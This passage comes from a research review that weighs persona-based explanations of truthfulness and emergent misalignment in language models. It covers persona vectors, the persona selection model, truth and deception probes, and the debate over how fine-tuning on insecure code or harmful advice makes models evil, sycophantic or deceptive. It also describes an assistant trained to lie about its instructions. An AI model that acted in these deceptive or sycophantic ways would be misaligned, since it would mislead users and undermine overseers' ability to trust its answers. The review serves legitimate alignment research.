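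It is also unclear whether all ten are personas. Six involve sarcasm, understatement or scathing reviews, and three involve fiction or first-person narrative. These could equally be genres or tones of voice. Wang and colleagues define a persona broadly, as a consistent quality of a model's responses in behaviour, knowledge or style. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, instead describes personas as "types of people", which is closer to Joshi and colleagues' clusters.

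Wang and colleagues cite the 2024 paper, describe its hypothesis that a mixture of personas determines how factual a model is, and call it "in line with" their own findings. They single out as most relevant the result that fine-tuning on some facts can make a model more truthful about unrelated ones. This is an odd choice, because the fine-tuning on false answers transferred better and is the closer parallel to emergent misalignment. The citation appears in a survey of related work, and the researchers credit their method to earlier work on comparing models. The citation therefore shows that they knew the hypothesis and thought it fit their findings, but not that it led them to the experiment.

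### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that starts with the name of a trait, whereas Wang and colleagues started with a behaviour and searched for features that caused it. Given "hallucination" and a short description, a program writes prompts that encourage a model to make things up and prompts that discourage it. It then subtracts the model's activations for responses that don't show the trait from its activations for responses that do. The resulting direction is the persona vector. Li and colleagues had found their directions for truthful answers in much the same way.

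The researchers worked with two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also ran experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Steering with the hallucination vector made the models invent information.

The strength of the vectors' activity before the model began to answer also predicted how much of the trait the answer would show. Joshi and colleagues' probe similarly predicted truthfulness from the end of the question, but without hints in the instructions. Anthropic's test was easier because its instructions to the model ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it.

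Fine-tuning a model on a training set whose worst content was mistaken answers to mathematics problems made it more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate. This fits with the OpenAI results if falsehood and malice have separate representations that bad training data tends to strengthen together. In that case, the damage from training can look like one bad character even though steering can change its traits separately.

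Anthropic tried two ways of preventing the damage. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning worked, but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards kept the models' behaviour good with little or no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. While the vector is supplying the bad trait, the model can fit the training data without changing itself to produce that trait.

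The vectors can also flag risky training data in advance, including examples that a language model judge had passed. For hallucination, these included conversations in which a user asked something too vague to answer and the model answered anyway. Such an example may contain nothing false, but it shows a willingness to proceed without the necessary information, which is a different failing from believing a myth. A hallucination vector is therefore a poor substitute for Joshi and colleagues' untruthful persona, even though both concern false answers. The vector also represents a single trait, whereas their persona was a group of sources that might share many traits.

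In this summary, Anthropic says only that the method builds on "prior research in the field", which is not evidence that it drew on the work of Joshi and colleagues.

### The persona selection model

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah combined these results into a general account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

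They describe post-training as an update on evidence. Before it, the model gives some weight to each hypothesis about what the Assistant is like. Each training example pairs an input x with a response y, and raises the weight of characters who would have responded that way. In symbols, for a character c,

new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × p(y | x, c)

A saboteur is more likely than a careful engineer to write insecure code that nobody asked for. Training a model on such code therefore makes the saboteur persona more probable, and that persona also behaves badly in other situations. If the user asked for the flaw, a helpful engineer would write it too, so training changes the probabilities little. This accounts for the result of Betley and colleagues' second control.

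The equation in the previous section for Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis has a similar form. There, the model infers a persona from the wording of a question while its weights stay fixed. Marks and colleagues apply the same kind of inference to training, where the result persists. They also use "persona" to mean a character, which could be a single memorable character from one film, whereas Joshi and colleagues use it to mean a cluster of sources. Under Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis, a model can extend truthfulness to a new topic only if truthful sources resemble each other. The persona selection model has no equivalent of that condition, which was the most testable part of the older hypothesis.

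Marks and colleagues say that their ideas are not original. Besides Andreas and janus, they list four earlier discussions, none by Joshi and colleagues. They are indirectly connected to the 2024 paper through the OpenAI study, which cites it, but they use that study for the toxic persona feature. On this evidence, the two accounts are similar, but no influence is documented.

They say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. At the other, the model is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

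An example in Marks and colleagues' appendix shows why this matters for truthfulness. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the assistant misleads its users although neither character is dishonest, so a search for an untruthful persona would find nothing.

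### The dispute over prediction

Persona accounts of emergent misalignment appeal even to some people who doubt their wider usefulness. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical forum post, includes the phenomenon among the many observations that persona theory explains. A commenter on the forum version of Marks and colleagues' post objected that a persona theorist could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as well. The theorist could have said that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and badly trained, so a model that learned to write it should become a bad programmer and nothing worse.

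One of the post's authors replied that the training data doesn't look like ordinary carelessness, because the answers insert a vulnerability for no apparent reason. The commenter disagreed, saying that saboteurs are rare and plenty of programmers write code like that, for instance by giving every user of a computer full access to a file to make an error message go away. The author then estimated that the command granting such access appears unrequested in about a sixth of the examples, and added that the model fills in only a few lines each time, which always contain a vulnerability.

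How much the rarity of saboteurs matters depends on which characters one compares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the candidate characters are saboteurs and that a saboteur is ten times as likely as anyone else to write a given flawed answer. One example raises the saboteurs' share to 9%, two raise it to 50% and three to 91%, so after thousands of examples the starting share hardly matters. But a programmer who gets security wrong every time fits the data as well as a saboteur does. The examples don't distinguish between those two, so the commenter's point about rarity still applies there. A literal version of the update is also hard to reconcile with how many harmless answers misaligned models still give.

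The author conceded that the absence of emergent misalignment would not have been strong evidence against persona theory. Its presence could still be strong evidence for the theory. If emergent misalignment had a 30% chance under persona theory and a 3% chance under its rivals, seeing it would multiply the odds in favour of the theory by ten, while not seeing it would lower them by only about a quarter. But nobody wrote such numbers down beforehand. The commenter also complained about this and wanted surprising predictions made in advance. The author could only say that emergent misalignment had been one of the reasons for taking personas seriously in the first place.

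The author's better example was a later experiment in which Evans's group fine-tuned a model to use archaic bird names. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. The opposite story is much harder to tell here. The commenter tried, by imagining an internet subculture that enjoys outdated bird names, but admitted that this was "a stretch". That seems right to me, because old bird names are clearly associated with a period, whereas insecure code is associated with several kinds of people.

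Marks and colleagues use the persona selection model to make a testable prediction about honesty. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The developer could train it to say that it can't reveal them, which is honest, or that it doesn't know them, which is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to lie about this will make it more willing to lie about other things.

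## Tests of persona accounts (October 2025 to 2026)

In Marks and colleagues' prediction, honesty is a trait of a character. Joshi and colleagues had made the stronger claim that a model can tell truth from falsehood only if its training data contains groups of authors who resemble each other. Later experiments suggest that a model can learn to do this to some extent without recognising authors. They also suggest that playing a character who is wrong about the world changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true.

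### Learning truth from neighbouring statements

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. If the hypothesis holds, a model can use one false claim in a text to predict that others are likely to follow.

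One test of the idea used artificial data in which each example contains two claims, such as France's capital followed by "Paris" and Churchill's nationality followed by "British". With probability ρ, both answers are correct; otherwise, both are random. The examples have no named authors and no style, so the only clue to whether the second answer will be correct is whether the first one was.

Suppose a network has memorised all the facts. If it ignores the clue, it has to give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ every time. If it uses the clue, it can be certain after a correct first answer and spread its bets after a wrong one. When there are many possible answers, this improves its predictions by an average of

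H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example. That is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind current language models, on data that was 99% true. The uncertainty about whether an example was true was only 0.08 bits, but this was enough for the network to learn the distinction. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 training batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct second answer with near certainty even after a false first one. A linear probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident in the correct answer after a false statement.

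The separation comes from a cancellation. The network averages its internal vectors for the first subject and the first answer, and it learns vectors that roughly cancel when the answer is correct. A wrong answer leaves a large remainder. The network then rescales the result to a fixed length. After a correct pair, the vector contains little besides the prediction for the second answer, so rescaling magnifies that prediction and makes the network more confident. A linear probe can't tell true from false before the rescaling.

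The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels describe the events, not the accuracy of the article. An accurate report that a minister did not resign would still contain an event marked as false.

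They also tested Llama 3 8B on statements about which languages people speak. Putting two false statements rather than true ones before the test sentence made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. Steering the model towards true statements made the correct answer more likely again. These results fit the co-occurrence hypothesis, but they fit the persona hypothesis equally well, since false statements also suggest an unreliable author.

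Ravfogel and colleagues cite Joshi and colleagues for the assumption that speakers tend to be consistently more or less truthful, and present co-occurrence as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis. They stress that their network differs in needing no cues in the wording.

Their result supports one part of the persona hypothesis and undercuts another. The hidden setting that makes an example true or false works like a persona with two values, and reliable authors are the most obvious reason true statements would cluster in real text. But the network infers the setting by checking a claim against its memory, without comparing authors. If large models can do this too, they need text in which true statements cluster, whether because of careful writers or careful editors, but they don't need recognisable groups of truthful authors.

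However, the mechanism doesn't replace the persona hypothesis for popular misconceptions, because the true answer in this experiment is the most frequent one. If most pages repeat a myth, the network will memorise the myth, and a trustworthy context will make it repeat the myth more confidently. To do better, the network would have to distinguish the minority of sources that are reliable, which a truthful persona would allow it to do.

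### General and specific directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied how far a single direction for truth extends. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of statement: true by definition, true of the world, logically valid, true within a work of fiction, and ethically right. They also collected sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

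Ying and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the data together worked on all of it. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of truth picks up a mixture of them.

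In one of their datasets, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labeled false statements as honest because they followed the instruction. A probe trained on these reversed labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, mostly ranking false ones above true ones. The activations therefore still carried information about factual truth while the model was supposed to be speaking as a liar. However, probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than guessing on this dataset, so the role had disturbed the representation they relied on.

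Joshi and colleagues' probe did much better on some topics than others, which made them suspect that there were several small clusters of truthful agents. The spectrum of directions and the steering result both fit that suspicion better than they fit one general truthful persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction reduced it. These effects were small, and the general direction may have done badly because it also had to cover sycophancy, which the test questions did not involve.

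Some of the structure comes from post-training. In the pretrained version of the 70B model, probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Both versions learned from the same authors in the pretraining data, so those authors can't explain the difference. Ying and colleagues do not cite the persona hypothesis, so the connection is only a resemblance.

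### Persona axes as lie detectors

Poor transfer between datasets makes it hard to use probes to catch a model lying. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to solve this problem with personas. They build on Joshi and colleagues, whom they credit with the idea that a model that infers an author also adopts that author's habits of truthfulness. Their method comes from another 2026 study, which mapped how strongly a model expresses its default assistant character.

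The researchers built a deception axis by having a model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a plausible denier, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Each character answered the same ten questions about what to disclose. The researchers averaged the activations over each character's answers, subtracted the mean of the resulting vectors from each one, and found the directions along which the characters differed most. The first direction cleanly separated honest characters from deceptive ones, and the default assistant lay near the honest group. They built a sycophancy axis in the same way from five flatterers and five critics.

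They then tested the axes on ten datasets:

| Behaviour | Datasets, with number of test examples |
|---|---|
| Deception | AILiar (40), Roleplaying (150), ConvGame (113), InstrDec (201), HarmPressureChoice (201) |
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy Dataset (30), Open-Ended Sycophancy (22), OEQ Validation (40), OEQ Indirectness (40), OEQ Framing (40) |

A text's position on an axis gave some indication of whether it was deceptive or sycophantic, without any training on labelled examples. The researchers also trained probes using only a text's position along the first three directions. For most pairs of datasets, these transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred worst. They were somewhat less accurate when training and test examples came from the same dataset, and on a few pairs where transfer was already good. The sycophancy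 datasets formed two groups, and probes transferred poorly between them, but using the persona directions improved that transfer. An axis built from both kinds of character helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

Part of the gain may have little to do with personas. An ordinary probe on a model this size has about 3,000 weights to fit, and the smallest training set had 84 examples, so it can easily overfit to quirks of the dataset. A probe with three inputs is much less prone to this. Mahadik and Skapars compared their directions with random ones and with directions taken from the datasets, which is the right control. But they tested only two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B, and treat the 8B results as secondary because the smaller model's responses had shaped the axes.

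The study uses the persona hypothesis more than it tests it. The experiment doesn't vary the training data, so it can't show whether clusters of authors are necessary. The deceptive characters also mislead mainly by leaving things out, and they know what they are hiding, unlike someone who sincerely believes a myth.

### Playing a character who is wrong

Historical figures are a better test of sincere error, because they believed things that a modern model has learned are false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They compared false statements that each persona would have believed with false statements it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether,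 but not that the Sun orbits the Earth.

They gave Llama 3.3 70B each persona in four ways:

- a prompt describing the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the person
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer process that trains the model towards a written description of the character and then on the character's reflections about itself

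For comparison, they also fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice to produce emergent misalignment.

A truth probe then scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The researchers also had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a third test, they checked whether the model used the claim when answering a related question.

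| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting made the model identify as the character every time, but barely changed what it represented as true. The biographical examples also barely changed this, but they are a weaker test because even 32 of them made the model adopt the identity only half the time. Under both methods, role-play lowered the probe's scores for true and false statements, but lowered them least for falsehoods that the persona believed. This held for all 15 personas.

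The model fine-tuned as Darwin illustrates shallow role-play. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues' plain-language summary, it asserts that the aether carries light. When told that experts disagree, it stays in character but gives up the belief, saying that it is not a physicist.

The prompt did not move the aether claim to the true side, as it should have if a truth probe detected only what the current speaker would assert. The direction that separates what a persona believes from what it rejects was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model seems to represent both the persona's beliefs and the truth, much as Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic network computed both answers. This is good evidence against the simplest persona account of truth probes, in which they detect the model's estimate of the author. It is weaker evidence against the claim about training data,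 because Darwin was a careful writer with old information, and a model might reasonably group him with truthful authors.

Open Character Training had a deeper effect, making the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A persona can therefore affect a model's representation of truth, at least in a large model with enough training. The effect was weaker in Qwen 3 8B.

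The comparison with emergent misalignment is less exact than it appears in the table. The 0.28 comes from statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, the category whose scores moved most among the 13 tested. Scores for neutral statements barely moved. The 0.12 also matches a figure that Sturgeon and colleagues give elsewhere for a different layer. The probe partly tracks plausibility, since the personas' false beliefs already scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning.

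Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's view of the world. They point out that emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction far more than ordinary persona fine-tuning did. But Open Character Training rotated it even more, so the amount of rotation doesn't distinguish a new worldview from a deeply trained character. They do not cite Joshi and colleagues.

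### The case against a misaligned persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that ordinary generalisation, not personas, explains emergent misalignment. In their view, a model trained on bad answers gives bad answers to prompts that resemble the training prompts.

They measured this resemblance before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations to get a central point c. For a test prompt with activations a, they then computed

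distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

which is 0 when a and c point in the same direction. The test prompts were 822 real chatbot requests that a model could answer in a harmful way. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data got worse answers. In the original models it was only −0.07, which shows that the nearby prompts did not simply invite worse answers from any model.

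The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation, so it doesn't show that distance predicts individual answers as well. They reported the best layer for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Distance did not predict how answers changed when the researchers added random tokens to a prompt or paraphrased it. A direction fitted to the misaligned model's own scores did better, but fitting it requires a model that is already misaligned.

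Two further results are harder for persona accounts to explain. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. Models trained on different data also didn't always share a direction for misalignment. A version of Olmo 3.1 32B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

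To test persona switching directly, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models given an evil system prompt or eight examples of evil answers. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 with the evil prompt and +0.43 with the examples. They conclude that a general switch to an evil persona can't explain what fine-tuning does. But with the evil prompt, the correlation varied widely among the four models. It was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma 3 27B.

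Defenders of persona accounts can reply that few of these accounts require a complete switch. Joshi and colleagues' models infer a persona from the wording of each question, so fine-tuning should strengthen a bad persona most in contexts like the training data. A system prompt applies to every request equally, which could explain why distance from the training data matters less there. Distance also predicts where the bad behaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice should lead to hostility towards humans. The lack of a common direction is a more serious problem. Defenders can reply that different data selects different bad personas, but they then have to predict which data selects which persona.

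Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers. A persona account would need to predict this difference. If it can call a model's persona frank or deceitful after the fact, it can explain either answer, since a deceitful character would naturally claim to be good.

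Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so fine-tuning itself causes much of the damage. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift towards a bad character and lose some of its ability to tell characters apart.

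The last challenge is about where the bad characters come from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, confirmed in four open models that steering single features can cause or suppress misalignment, as Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-4o. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features, many of which were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also answered incoherently about a third of the time. Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material raised the rate to as much as 10.8%, with far less incoherence.

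Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that clear answers in an assistant's voice may do this more efficiently than human-written web pages, which would help the defender. However, they also presented the web pages as the assistant's replies, so on the persona selection model those pages should have counted as evidence about the assistant's character too. The defender has to argue that a blog post about a villain is weak evidence about the character of whoever is answering. Fine-tuning on harmful answers that people wrote as replies to questions would help to settle this, and Vetter and colleagues list that experiment as future work.
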